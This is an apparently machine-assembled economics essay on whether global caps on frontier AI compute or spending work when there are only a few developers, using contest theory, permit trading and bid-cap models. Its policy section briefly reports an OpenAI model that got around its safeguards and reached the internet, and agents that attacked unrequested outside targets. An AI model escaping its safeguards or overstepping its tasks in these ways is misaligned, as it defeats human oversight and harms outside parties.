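# Global caps on frontier AI compute or spending when there are few developers

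## What a global cap would limit, and what "second best" means

A global cap on frontier AI limits how much computing power frontier developers may use or how much money they may spend. Frontier developers are companies or state bodies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The cap binds all of them at the same time, in every participating country. Computing power, or "compute", means the chips, data centers and electricity that a developer uses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the uses of compute into three: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so a developer that puts more chips into one use has fewer for the others.

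In economic theory, such a cap can improve a race among many small competitors under certain conditions, but frontier AI has only a handful of competitors, each large enough to affect the others.

### Why a regulator might cap an input

Frontier developers compete for commercial leadership, but they share a danger. In Gan's model, a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI at any one developer destroys what every developer stands to earn. The first developer to build a very capable system has the best chance of gaining that leadership. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Economists call the rest an externality, which is a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others and that the party does not take into account.

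The gap can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three developers each own a business worth 300 billion dollars, and one considers a faster research program that raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three businesses by one percentage point. Their combined expected loss is 9 billion dollars, but the developer considering the program counts only its own 3 billion and goes ahead if it expects to gain more than that. If it expects to gain 5 billion, 4 billion of it from customers it would take from rivals, the industry as a whole gains only 1 billion in exchange for the expected loss of 9 billion. The developers also don't count what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

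A developer that sees all this may still not slow down, because it may reason that a rival will press ahead if it holds back (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). OpenAI reported that it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it asked for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. This is OpenAI's own account of its sacrifice, but it is consistent with the theory.

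The most direct remedy would be for the regulator to set the right amount of safety effort and require every developer to supply it, but safety effort is hard to observe. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, partly because companies know more than the regulator and partly because much research is a mixture of both. Compute is easier to control. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier research, training and use all rely heavily on large amounts of compute, which comes from a very specific supply chain.

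An input is only a proxy for harm, though. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that training compute does not track every risk of a model, and that better algorithms can sharply reduce the compute a given capability requires. The AI Futures Project also objects that holding research to a constant percentage of compute adds most of the extra months early, at fairly low capability, whereas the months that matter most come late. It sees a political advantage in rules of this type because they affect all frontier companies equally, so a government cannot easily use them to punish a company it dislikes.

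### First best and second best

The first best is the outcome a planner with full information and control over every decision would choose. For frontier AI, this planner would set each developer's speed, its safety effort and the uses of the finished systems. No regulator has that much control. The second best is the best outcome achievable when at least one distortion cannot be removed, for example when a regulator can limit total spending but cannot dictate safety effort.

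The idea of the second best comes from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy reaches its first best only if several conditions all hold. They showed that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. Removing one distortion while another remains can make people better off or worse off. The theorem gives no general rule for telling which, so each case needs its own analysis.

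In a small invented market, buyers value the first unit of an AI service at 100 and each further unit at 1 less than the one before. Each unit costs 20 to produce and does 30 of harm to outsiders. A safety measure costing 5 per unit would cut that harm to 10, but no seller pays for it because the benefit goes to other people. Net benefit is what the units are worth to buyers, minus production costs, safety costs and harm.

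| Situation | Safety measure in use | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sellers, no cap | No | 80 | 800 |
| Planner sets quantity and safety (first best) | Yes | 65 | about 2,110 |
| Best cap on quantity alone (second best) | No | 50 | 1,250 |
| A single seller, no cap | No | 40 | 1,200 |

Many competing sellers push the price down to the production cost of 20, and buyers take 80 units. With the safety measure, the full cost is 35 per unit, and the planner stops at 65 units, where the last unit is worth that cost. A regulator who cannot impose the measure faces a full cost of 50 per unit and should stop at 50 units. The right limit depends on the distortion that the regulator cannot remove, so the regulator should not copy the planner's limit. A cap at 65 units yields a net benefit of about 1,140, which is less than a cap at 50 yields.

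The last row is relevant to an industry with few firms. A single seller holds output down to 40 to keep its price up, which also limits the harm. If a competition authority broke up this monopoly and did nothing else, sales would double and net benefit would fall from 1,200 to 800. A cap of 50, the best level for the market with many sellers, would not affect the single seller because it already produces less than that.

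Unlike the sellers in this toy market, frontier AI developers are in a contest in which all of them pay to compete and the winner gets most of the reward. While a few ordinary sellers tend to produce too little, a few contestants may well spend too much, because part of what each gains by spending more is taken from the others. So it is not obvious whether the small number of AI developers reduces the externality or makes it worse, and Lipsey and Lancaster's result is a reason not to assume either.

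Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets one research share for every laboratory to maximize their joint payoff. That payoff leaves out what customers gain and what people outside the industry lose, so maximizing it is not the same as reaching a social optimum. A cap that moved developers exactly to the common speed they prefer could still be too loose or too tight for everybody else.

### The forms a cap can take

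| Form of cap | What it limits | What developers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | The size of any single run | The number of runs, and the capability each operation yields |
| Chips or compute per developer | One developer's total | The split between research, safety and customers |
| Aggregate cap with permits | The total of all developers | Who uses how much, through trade in permits |
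| Maximum research share | The fraction of compute spent on making models more capable | The total amount of compute |
| Spending cap | Money spent on frontier development | What the money buys, as chips and algorithms improve |

Some laws already set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's is 10^25 operations, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York use 10^26. According to LawAI, a developer that crosses a training threshold in the American and European initiatives may continue but takes on duties such as reporting, evaluating capabilities and monitoring incidents, so these thresholds are not caps. A critic of the industry's lobbying, quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), puts today's frontier models at about 10^27 operations. Hot Air is a hostile opinion site and the figure is round, but if it is roughly right, a hard cap at the European threshold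 would forbid any training run larger than about one hundredth of the current frontier.

The most detailed recent work is on the research share. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors verify the disclosures, and then move compute out of capability research. In their worked example, this research falls from 64 percent of a company's compute to about 20 percent, while compute for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research, by one year. They do not expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to build something more durable.

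Setting a minimum share of compute for other uses can also cap research. The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety work whose results they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for other research.

Limiting the share of compute that goes to research is weaker than limiting the amount, because total compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that four times the research compute gives only twice the pace. In his calibration, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to only 22.1 months. The slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had without the limit. The scenario is illustrative and different assumptions would change the figures, but growth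 in compute would still weaken a limit on the share wherever that growth is fast.

Permits would fix the total and let developers trade shares of it, much as power stations trade emission permits. A spending cap needs a definition of frontier spending, which is hard to write when the same data center both trains models and serves customers.

### How many developers there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the front a company has to be to count as one. Hot Air lists six American companies: Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers who model the race usually assume fewer. The AI Futures Project assumes three and Gan adopts that number, while Fudenberg and Koh study two.

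The other developers near the front are Chinese. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote at the end of November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some measures show a smaller gap. Hot Air cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 4 November, is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence, and Amodei has an interest in how large the lead looks. There are probably three to six American companies at the front and several Chinese ones less than a year behind. A global cap would have to cover both groups, but they would still be far from "many" participants.

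Spending is at least as concentrated. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that the well-known surge in technology capital spending came from fewer than six of them, over two years. The data cover only S&P 500 companies, so they leave out privately owned developers. Anthropic, for example, listed its shares only in November 2026, at a valuation that Hot Air puts at about $1.5 trillion.

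Compute is harder to break down by developer. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Until something like that exists, outsiders have to estimate. For China as a whole, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that compute rented abroad made up about a fifth of the country's AI compute in November 2026, and about a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models.

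### Where policy stands in December 2026

The current debate took shape in July 2026 with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Futures Project reported that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and Fudenberg and Koh later counted over 1,300 signatories. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but it did not propose a cap.

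In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development, because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with access like that of employees, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The second step includes limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

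The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it and committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan applies his model to the Accord and concludes that it would not slow the race. Audits may lower risk by improving safety work, but each signatory still gains as much as before from going faster. This conclusion depends little on the model's numbers because it follows almost directly from the lack of penalties and a speed limit.

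In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation and calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". One principle is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to build the next one. He does not favor caps. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers that an agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and he names no values for the thresholds. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's leaders also favored capability thresholds, with safeguards required before a system crosses each one.

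Others want stricter measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. A draft treaty for an international compute cap is also circulating.

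No government appears to have capped the compute or spending of its own frontier developers. The closest thing is an American export rule of 16 November, aimed at Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, anyone supplying chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if the center gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Officials will decide applications case by case, and it is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule restrains one group of competitors to benefit another, whereas a global cap would limit both.

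New US legislation is unlikely to become law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

Suspicion of the companies' motives is common throughout the debate. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. The suspicion is reasonable even if it is wrong about Anthropic, because a limit on everyone's effort can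 considerably benefit the leading companies.

The theoretical case for a cap assumes many developers, each too small for its own choices to affect permit prices, what the regulator knows, or rivals' plans. Each frontier company can plausibly affect all three, so it is unclear whether the result for many developers holds for a few.

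## The benchmark: why a cap can work with many developers

The benchmark draws on contest economics, which describes how much competitors spend when all of them pay and one wins, and environmental economics, which describes how firms can share out a fixed total of pollution at the lowest cost. Economists developed both theories for other problems, mostly lobbying and industrial pollution, so the benchmark is carried over from those fields and is not a theorem about AI laboratories.

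### How much a contest costs

Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest by its participants, the effort each can make, the cost of that effort, a prize, and a rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Its opening example is an election in which each party's chance of taking office equals its share of all advertising. Economists call a contest with this rule a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study the pursuit of government favors.

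In an AI version, N equal developers compete for one prize worth V, which could be the profits of commercial leadership. A developer that spends x while its rivals together spend Y wins with probability x/(x + Y). Its expected profit is

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

One more dollar of spending costs a dollar and raises the expected prize by VY/(x + Y)². The developer keeps spending until the gain equals the cost:

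VY/(x + Y)² = 1.

Equal developers all settle on the same x, so a developer's rivals spend (N − 1)x and the whole field spends Nx. With these values the condition becomes V(N − 1)/(N²x) = 1. Each developer therefore spends V(N − 1)/N², and total spending is

V(N − 1)/N.

For a prize of 120 billion dollars, the formula gives these amounts, in billions:

| Developers | Spending of each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
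|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 80 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 108 | 1.2 |

As the number of developers grows, each spends less, but total spending rises toward the full value of the prize. The factor (N − 1)/N arises because part of the chance of winning that an extra dollar buys comes at the expense of the developer's own earlier dollars. That part is half with two equal developers and a tenth with ten. In this simple model, a small field therefore limits its spending somewhat even without a regulator.

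Economists call such a prize a rent, and say that competitors dissipate it when they use up its value fighting for it. In the early work of Tullock, Anne Krueger and Richard Posner, competitors spend a dollar for every dollar of rent, as Higgins, Shughart and Tollison recount in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*. Under the formula, two developers dissipate half of the prize and ten dissipate 90 percent, and dissipation approaches 100 percent only as the number of developers grows without limit. The losses can still be large. Corchón calculates that a monopoly facing a straight-line demand curve destroys a quarter of the value its market could create. If firms also spend the entire monopoly profit on becoming the monopolist, and this spending produces nothing useful, the loss rises to three quarters.

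### An equal cap on equal developers

Spending on AI produces something useful. Corchón distinguishes contests that create nothing of value, many of which a planner would stop, from contests such as research and development, which a planner might subsidize. Frontier AI resembles a research contest with a shared danger, so the best total spending may well be above zero but below what the developers would choose.

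Suppose that a planner can set total spending but not safety effort, and that its second-best total is 50 billion.

The planner can reach a total of 50 by limiting each developer to 50/N, which is 25 with two developers, about 16.7 with three and 5 with ten. When all of them spend their limit, one more dollar would bring a developer an expected 1.20 dollars with two developers, 1.60 with three and 2.16 with ten, so each would like to spend more and none wants to spend less.

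The only stable outcome is for every developer to spend up to the limit. A developer that spends less than its rivals gains more from an extra dollar than they do, because that dollar takes less away from its own existing chances. If it did not want to spend more, even below the limit, the bigger spenders would want to cut back. In a stable outcome, all developers therefore spend the same amount, and the limit is the only permitted amount that none of them would want to change.

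*A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (Klunover and Morgan, 2019) studies a more general restriction, in which two identical contestants may choose only certain levels of effort. Both choose one of the two permitted levels nearest to the level they would choose without the restriction. A plain cap permits nothing above that unrestricted level, and the steps of the proof imply that both contestants choose the cap.

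Under the cap, each developer spends less but still has a 1/N chance of winning, because only relative spending affects the odds. With ten developers, combined profit rises from 12 billion to 70 billion.

An equal cap works for two equal developers as well as for ten, as long as it is below what they would otherwise spend. A target of 70 would restrain three developers, who would otherwise spend 80, but would have no effect on two, who would spend 60.

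Whether a cap of 50 restrains anyone also depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a more general formula. If a contestant's chances depend on its spending raised to the power 1/γ, where γ is at least 1, total spending is the prize multiplied by (N − 1)/(Nγ). In Gan's model, pace rises with the square root of research compute. If a developer's chances were proportional to its pace, γ would be 2 and the totals in the table would halve, to 30, 40 and 54. A cap of 50 would then make no difference with six or fewer developers. A regulator that ignored these diminishing returns could easily set the cap too high to reduce spending.

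### Unequal developers and tradable permits

A large number of developers starts to matter when the developers differ. Suppose there are ten strong developers and ten weak ones, with all amounts in billions. A strong developer that already spends x gains 5 − x, net of cost, from the next unit of spending, while a weak one gains 3 − x. Without a cap, each strong developer spends 5 and each weak one spends 3, for a total of 80.

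Capping every developer at 2.5 units brings total spending down to 50. But at that cap, another unit is worth 2.5 to a strong developer and only 0.5 to a weak one, so moving some spending from weak developers to strong ones would raise their combined benefit without raising the total. A regulator that knew both types' benefit curves could set a separate limit for each, but regulators rarely know them.

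Tradable permits solve this problem. The regulator issues permits for 50 units, gives each developer 2.5 and lets them trade. A price-taking developer acts as if its own trades do not move the price. It buys permits while another unit is worth more to it than the price, and sells them while its last unit is worth less. Every developer stops trading when its last unit is worth exactly the price. Since they all face the same price, the last unit is worth the same to everyone, and no further trade can raise the combined benefit.

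In the example, the permit price settles at 1.5, with strong developers spending 3.5 and weak ones 1.5. A strong developer gains 2 from its extra unit of spending and pays 1.5 for the permit, while a weak developer gives up 1 and receives 1.5. Compared with the equal cap, trade adds 10 billion in gains across the ten pairs and leaves total spending at 50.

The initial allocation of permits affects how much money each developer ends up with, but not who finally uses the permits. If the regulator gave all the permits to the weak developers, 5 each, every strong developer would buy 3.5 at the same price of 1.5.

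Tietenberg's *The Evolution of Emissions Trading* credits Tom Crocker with applying the idea to air pollution and John Dales with applying it to water, both in the 1960s. It says the idea appeals because the regulator can meet its target at the lowest cost without knowing any firm's costs. Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972) gave the rigorous proof. Hahn and Stavins's *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2010) summarizes the result, which is that, in theory, trade in permits divides pollution control among firms at the lowest total cost, whatever the initial allocation.

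Kenneth Arrow had shown that adding markets for externalities could in principle make an economy efficient. Montgomery begins his paper by pointing out that each of these markets would have one buyer and one seller, and nothing would compel them to behave competitively. Permits avoid this problem by putting all polluters into a common market, but this helps only if the industry has enough polluters.

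Because the first allocation of permits doesn't change the policy's cost, a government can use it to win political support. Hahn and Stavins give the example of the 1990 amendments to the American Clean Air Act. Legislators awarded extra allowances to power companies in Ohio, which relied on high-sulfur coal, and gained the key support of Ohio senator John Glenn. Governments negotiating a global AI cap could compensate reluctant developers or countries in the same way.

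The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, while a billion dollars of capability research is presumably more dangerous at a careless developer than at a careful one. Tietenberg describes the same problem for local air pollution, where a plant close to a monitoring point does more harm than a distant one. A single price per ton is then not enough, and a permit has to allow fewer emissions from plants that do more harm. Montgomery's proof covers this case. But to apply it to AI, a regulator would have to rate how dangerous each developer's spending is, which would bring back much of the information problem that permits were supposed to remove.

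When developers are in a contest, part of what each gains from a permit comes at its rivals' expense. Trade moves permits to the developers that gain most from them, and these may not be the developers whose research benefits society most.

The example also assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. In a plain Tullock contest with many small developers, each extra unit is worth almost as much to a developer as the one before. If the developers valued the prize differently, the one that valued it most would keep buying permits until it was no longer small.

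### When new developers can enter

So far, the number of developers has been fixed. Suppose instead that each developer must pay an entry cost F before it can compete, for example to hire a team and build its first models. In the uncapped contest with N developers, each expects to earn V/N² before entry costs, so developers keep entering as long as V/N² is at least F. This gives N = √(V/F), and Corchón's formula for free entry reduces to the same rule.

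With V = 120 and F = 2, the rule gives 7.7, so seven developers enter. An eighth would expect to earn 1.9, which is less than the entry cost of 2. The seven spend about 103 on the contest and 14 on entry, or 117 in total.

Now suppose that a regulator limits each developer to c. If the cap binds, a developer expects to win V/N and pays c + F, so entry continues until

V/N = c + F.

Multiplying both sides by N gives N(c + F) = V, so total outlay equals the prize whatever the cap, apart from rounding to whole developers. With c = 4 there is room for 20 developers, who spend 80 on the contest and 40 on entry. The cap reduces contest spending from 103 to 80, but a regulator that multiplied the cap by the seven developers it could see would have expected it to fall to 28. Total outlay rises slightly, from 117 to 120.

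The same prize and entry cost give the following results under other rules, in billions and rounded:

| Rule | Developers | Contest spending | Entry costs | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 7 | 103 | 14 | 117 |
| Cap of 4 per developer | 20 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Cap of 50/7 per developer | 13 | 93 | 26 | 119 |
| Aggregate cap of 50, newcomers buy permits | 7 | 50 | 14 | 64 |
| Aggregate cap of 50, newcomers get free equal shares | 35 | 50 | 70 | 120 |
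| At most three developers, no spending cap | 3 | 80 | 6 | 86 |

A planner that wanted total contest spending of 50 and expected the number of developers to stay at seven would choose the cap of 50/7 per developer. But more developers would enter, bringing the total to 93. A planner that foresaw entry could still bring contest spending down to 50 with a much tighter cap of about 1.4 per developer, but 35 developers would then enter and together spend 70 on entry.

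An aggregate cap keeps contest spending at 50 however many developers there are, but it keeps newcomers out only if they must pay for permits. When total spending is fixed at 50, each additional unit raises a developer's chance of winning by one fiftieth, which is worth 2.4. The developer still has to spend the unit, so a permit is worth 1.4. A newcomer that pays this price makes no profit on its permits and cannot recover its entry cost. If newcomers receive a free share of the permits, they keep entering until entry costs have used up the savings from the cap. Only an aggregate cap that makes newcomers pay for permits, or a direct limit on entry, lowers the total outlay.

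Both remedies leave profits to compete for. Under the aggregate cap with purchased permits, the seven developers together keep 56 of the 120. Higgins and colleagues point out that if an authority sets the number of contestants, people will spend money to influence that number, which shifts the waste from the contest to the decision about how many can enter. A regulator that hands out valuable permits should expect similar lobbying.

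This contest is an extreme case of a general result on excess entry. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) compares the number of firms that enter a market with the number chosen by a planner who can control entry but not how firms behave afterwards, which is also a second-best problem. If firms sell the same product above marginal cost, and each sells less when another enters, too many firms tend to enter, because a newcomer counts all of its sales as a gain even though it takes some of them from existing firms. New product varieties can offset or reverse this effect. In the Tullock contest the prize is fixed, so a newcomer takes its entire expected prize from others. Frontier AI is less extreme to the extent that another developer brings better or cheaper models.

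An entry cost of 2 is low for a prize of 120. In this model, three developers enter without a cap if the entry cost is between 7.5 and 13.3. Suppose it is 10 and the planner caps each of the three at 50/3. A fourth developer then enters but a fifth does not, and contest spending is about 67, down from 80 without the cap. High entry costs therefore limit how far newcomers can undo a per-developer cap, though even one newcomer raises spending to a third above the target of 50. Spending on entry may itself be dangerous, since a newcomer to frontier AI has to buy chips and train models to catch up, which is the kind of activity the planner wants to limit.

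### What the benchmark assumes

The contest rule is an assumption in its own right. Chances proportional to spending mean that a developer slightly behind still has a good chance of winning. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes the opposite extreme, an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins, and a cap can have quite different effects there. The other assumptions are these:

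- The developers are equal, or each is small enough to take the permit price as given. An equal cap needs the former and permit trading the latter. Klunover and Morgan show how the result for equal contestants can fail. One contestant values the prize at 1 and the other at 2, and they freely spend 2/9 and 4/9. If they may choose only 0.18, 0.2 or 5/9, the second moves up to 5/9 and the first drops to 0.18, although 0.2 is closer to its free choice. With permits, a large buyer or seller can move the price. Even price-taking in the permit market may not be enough. Sartzetakis, in *On the efficiency of competitive markets for input quotas*, finds that when a few firms dominate the product market, competitive trade transfers too many permits to the less efficient firm.

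- The developers do not respond strategically. Each chooses its spending once, at the same time as the others, and does not try to influence what rivals or the regulator will do later. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that the order of moves matters a great deal: if contestants act one after another, a small number of them can dissipate almost the whole prize. With two equal contestants the order makes no difference, so the change starts at three. Frontier developers announce models and data centers in turn and watch one another closely, so the figure of 80 for three developers may be too low.

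- The regulator's errors average out. Suppose it misjudges each developer's spending by about 20 percent, with errors that are independent of one another. For 100 equal developers the error in the total is about 2 percent, because independent errors shrink with the square root of the number. For three developers it is about 12 percent and for two about 14 percent. An error that applies to all developers alike, for example about how much capability a dollar buys, does not shrink at all.

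- The regulator can observe spending. A developer that can hide spending gains an advantage over those that comply, and it can sell permits that it ought to be using. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, compares permits with uniform standards when the regulator has incomplete information about both emissions and costs, as with air pollution in large cities. Frontier spending poses a similar problem wherever training and customer service share a data center.

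## A uniform spending cap on a few unequal developers

Frontier developers differ in their customers, their chips and what they could earn from leading, unlike the equal contestants in the benchmark. A uniform cap on a few unequal rivals can lower or raise total spending, depending on how likely a slightly bigger spender is to win.

### When the highest spender always wins

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, used an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins, to study two lobbyists competing for a political favor, and considered it appropriate for research and development contests too. Suppose that a leading developer values the prize at 10 billion dollars and a follower values it at 4 billion. (All amounts below are in billions.)

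The follower never spends more than 4, so the leader could win for certain by spending just over 4. But if the follower then stayed out, the leader would be wasting money, and if the leader cut back, the follower would outbid it. No fixed pair of amounts is stable, so both sides have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader picks an amount at random between 0 and 4 and spends 2 on average. The follower stays out 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, which makes its average 0.8. The expected total is

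(4/2)(1 + 4/10) = 2.8.

The leader wins whenever the follower stays out and half of the time when it doesn't, which gives it an 80 percent chance.

Now suppose that a regulator limits each developer's spending to 1.9. Both spend 1.9, so the total rises to 3.8 and the leader's chance of winning falls to 50 percent. Without the cap, the follower usually stays out because the leader can always outbid it, but the cap lets the follower force a tie. A 50 percent chance of winning a prize of 4 is worth 2 and costs 1.9, so the follower spends the full 1.9. The leader has to match it because it would lose if it spent any less.

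Caps between 2 and 4 leave expected spending unchanged. Under a cap of 3, for example, a tie at the limit is worth less to the follower than it costs, so both developers still randomize. The leader spends exactly 3 half of the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 2, so its average is still 2. A cap between 1.4 and 2 raises total spending. A cap below 1.4 lowers it, because two developers spending up to the limit then spend less than 2.8 together, the expected total without a cap. The caps that risk raising spending are therefore moderate ones, which are probably also the easiest to negotiate.

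A third developer that values the prize at 3 spends nothing without a cap, because only the two strongest bidders compete. Che and Gale show that a tight enough cap can bring such a bidder in. In this example, a cap of 1.1 holds total spending to 2.2, but tightening it to 0.95 brings in the third developer and raises the total to 2.85. That developer would earn an expected profit of only 0.05, though, so even a small entry cost would keep it out.

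Che and Gale also count the leader's lower chance of winning as a loss, because the prize goes more often to the side that values it less. As they point out, this is a loss only if private and social values match. A developer might value winning more because it has better uses for the technology, or because it worries less about a catastrophe. In the second case, shifting some of its chance of winning to a rival would be a benefit.

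The result depends on two further conditions. First, the developers must be clearly unequal. With values of 10 and 9.5, their expected total spending is already 9.26 without a cap, and no cap can raise it above 9.5. Second, the cap must stop the leader from outbidding the follower. Suppose both value the prize at 10, but the leader gets 2.5 times as much capability per dollar and the more capable system wins. Without a cap, expected total spending is 4 and the leader again wins 80 percent of the time. If each may spend at most 5, the leader can beat a follower that spends the full 5 by spending just over 2. Expected total spending falls to 2, and the leader's chance of winning rises to about 95 percent. A uniform spending cap therefore helps a follower that has less to gain from winning, but hurts one that has worse algorithms.

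### When extra spending only improves the odds

In the Tullock contest, where a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, the same two developers with values of 10 and 4 spend 2.04 and 0.82. The total of 2.86 is close to the auction's 2.8, but a cap affects it differently. When a cap limits the leader to 1.5, the follower raises its spending to 0.95, and the total falls to 2.45.

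The follower's response offsets only about a quarter of the leader's cut, and it can never offset all of it. If the leader spends the cap m and the follower spends y, the follower stops where its last dollar just pays for itself:

4m/(m + y)² = 1.

Total spending m + y is therefore √(4m), which falls as m falls. When the cap is below 1, it binds both developers and the total is 2m.

| Cap on each developer | All-pay auction: total | Leader's chance | Tullock contest: total | Leader's chance |
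|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 80% | 2.86 | 71% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 80% | 2.86 | 71% |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 50% | 2.76 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 50% | 2.45 | 61% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% |

Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that Che and Gale's perverse effect does not arise in this type of contest, which he calls a lottery. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, extended the analysis to several players. They found that when a higher bid does not guarantee victory, total bids are highest with no cap. They assumed a designer who wants high bids, and so advised against a cap. The same result is encouraging for a regulator that wants less spending, because it means a cap would not raise the total.

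A tight enough cap lowers total spending in both contests. With a cap of 1, total spending is 2 in either contest, so a regulator that is unsure which one it faces can still be confident that a strict cap will work.

### Caps that developers can exceed

Che and Gale's cap is rigid, so nobody can exceed it at any price. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, objected that real caps are rarely rigid. US baseball and basketball teams may exceed their salary caps if they pay a luxury tax. Israel fined Ehud Barak's party $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance rules in the 1999 election, which the party had won. The University of Oregon, which had to follow strict rules on recruiting athletes, spent $3 million on a football locker room.

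The perverse effect disappears if developers can pay to exceed the cap. Suppose they pay a dollar in fines for each dollar of research above 1. The leader can still outspend the follower, so the follower is as discouraged as before. Total outlays are the same as without the cap, averaging 2 for the leader and 0.8 for the follower, and the leader still wins 80 percent of the time. But some of that money now goes to fines, so expected research spending falls from 2.8 to about 2.0. That is a gain for a regulator that cares about dangerous research and not about developers' profits, and the fines can pay for something useful.

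Che and Gale (2006) replied under the same title. They accepted that fines leave total costs unchanged, even when one side can raise money more cheaply than the other. But they found two cases in which a cap that bidders can exceed still intensifies the contest. In one, the penalty is something like imprisonment, which adds the same burden to both sides and so shrinks the leader's relative advantage. In the other, bidders can replace money with effort. If the leader relies more on money, a cap can bind the leader alone, which makes the contest more even.

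The second case resembles a spending cap on a rich developer whose rival depends more on clever engineering. However, the quantity that rises in Che and Gale's reply is the bidders' total burden, which includes the risk of prison and the extra effort. A heavier burden need not mean more research or more capable systems.

How a government enforces a cap therefore matters as much as its level. A license required to operate is close to a rigid cap, while a tax on compute above a threshold is close to a luxury tax. A rigid cap gives more certainty about the maximum anyone can spend but, unlike a luxury tax, it can draw a discouraged follower back into the race.

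### Private information and larger fields

So far we have assumed that each developer knows exactly what the prize is worth to its rival. In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002) studied bidders who know only what the prize is worth to themselves. They found that a cap never raises the average bid if each further unit of a bid costs the same as the last or less, but can raise it if each further unit costs more and there are enough bidders.

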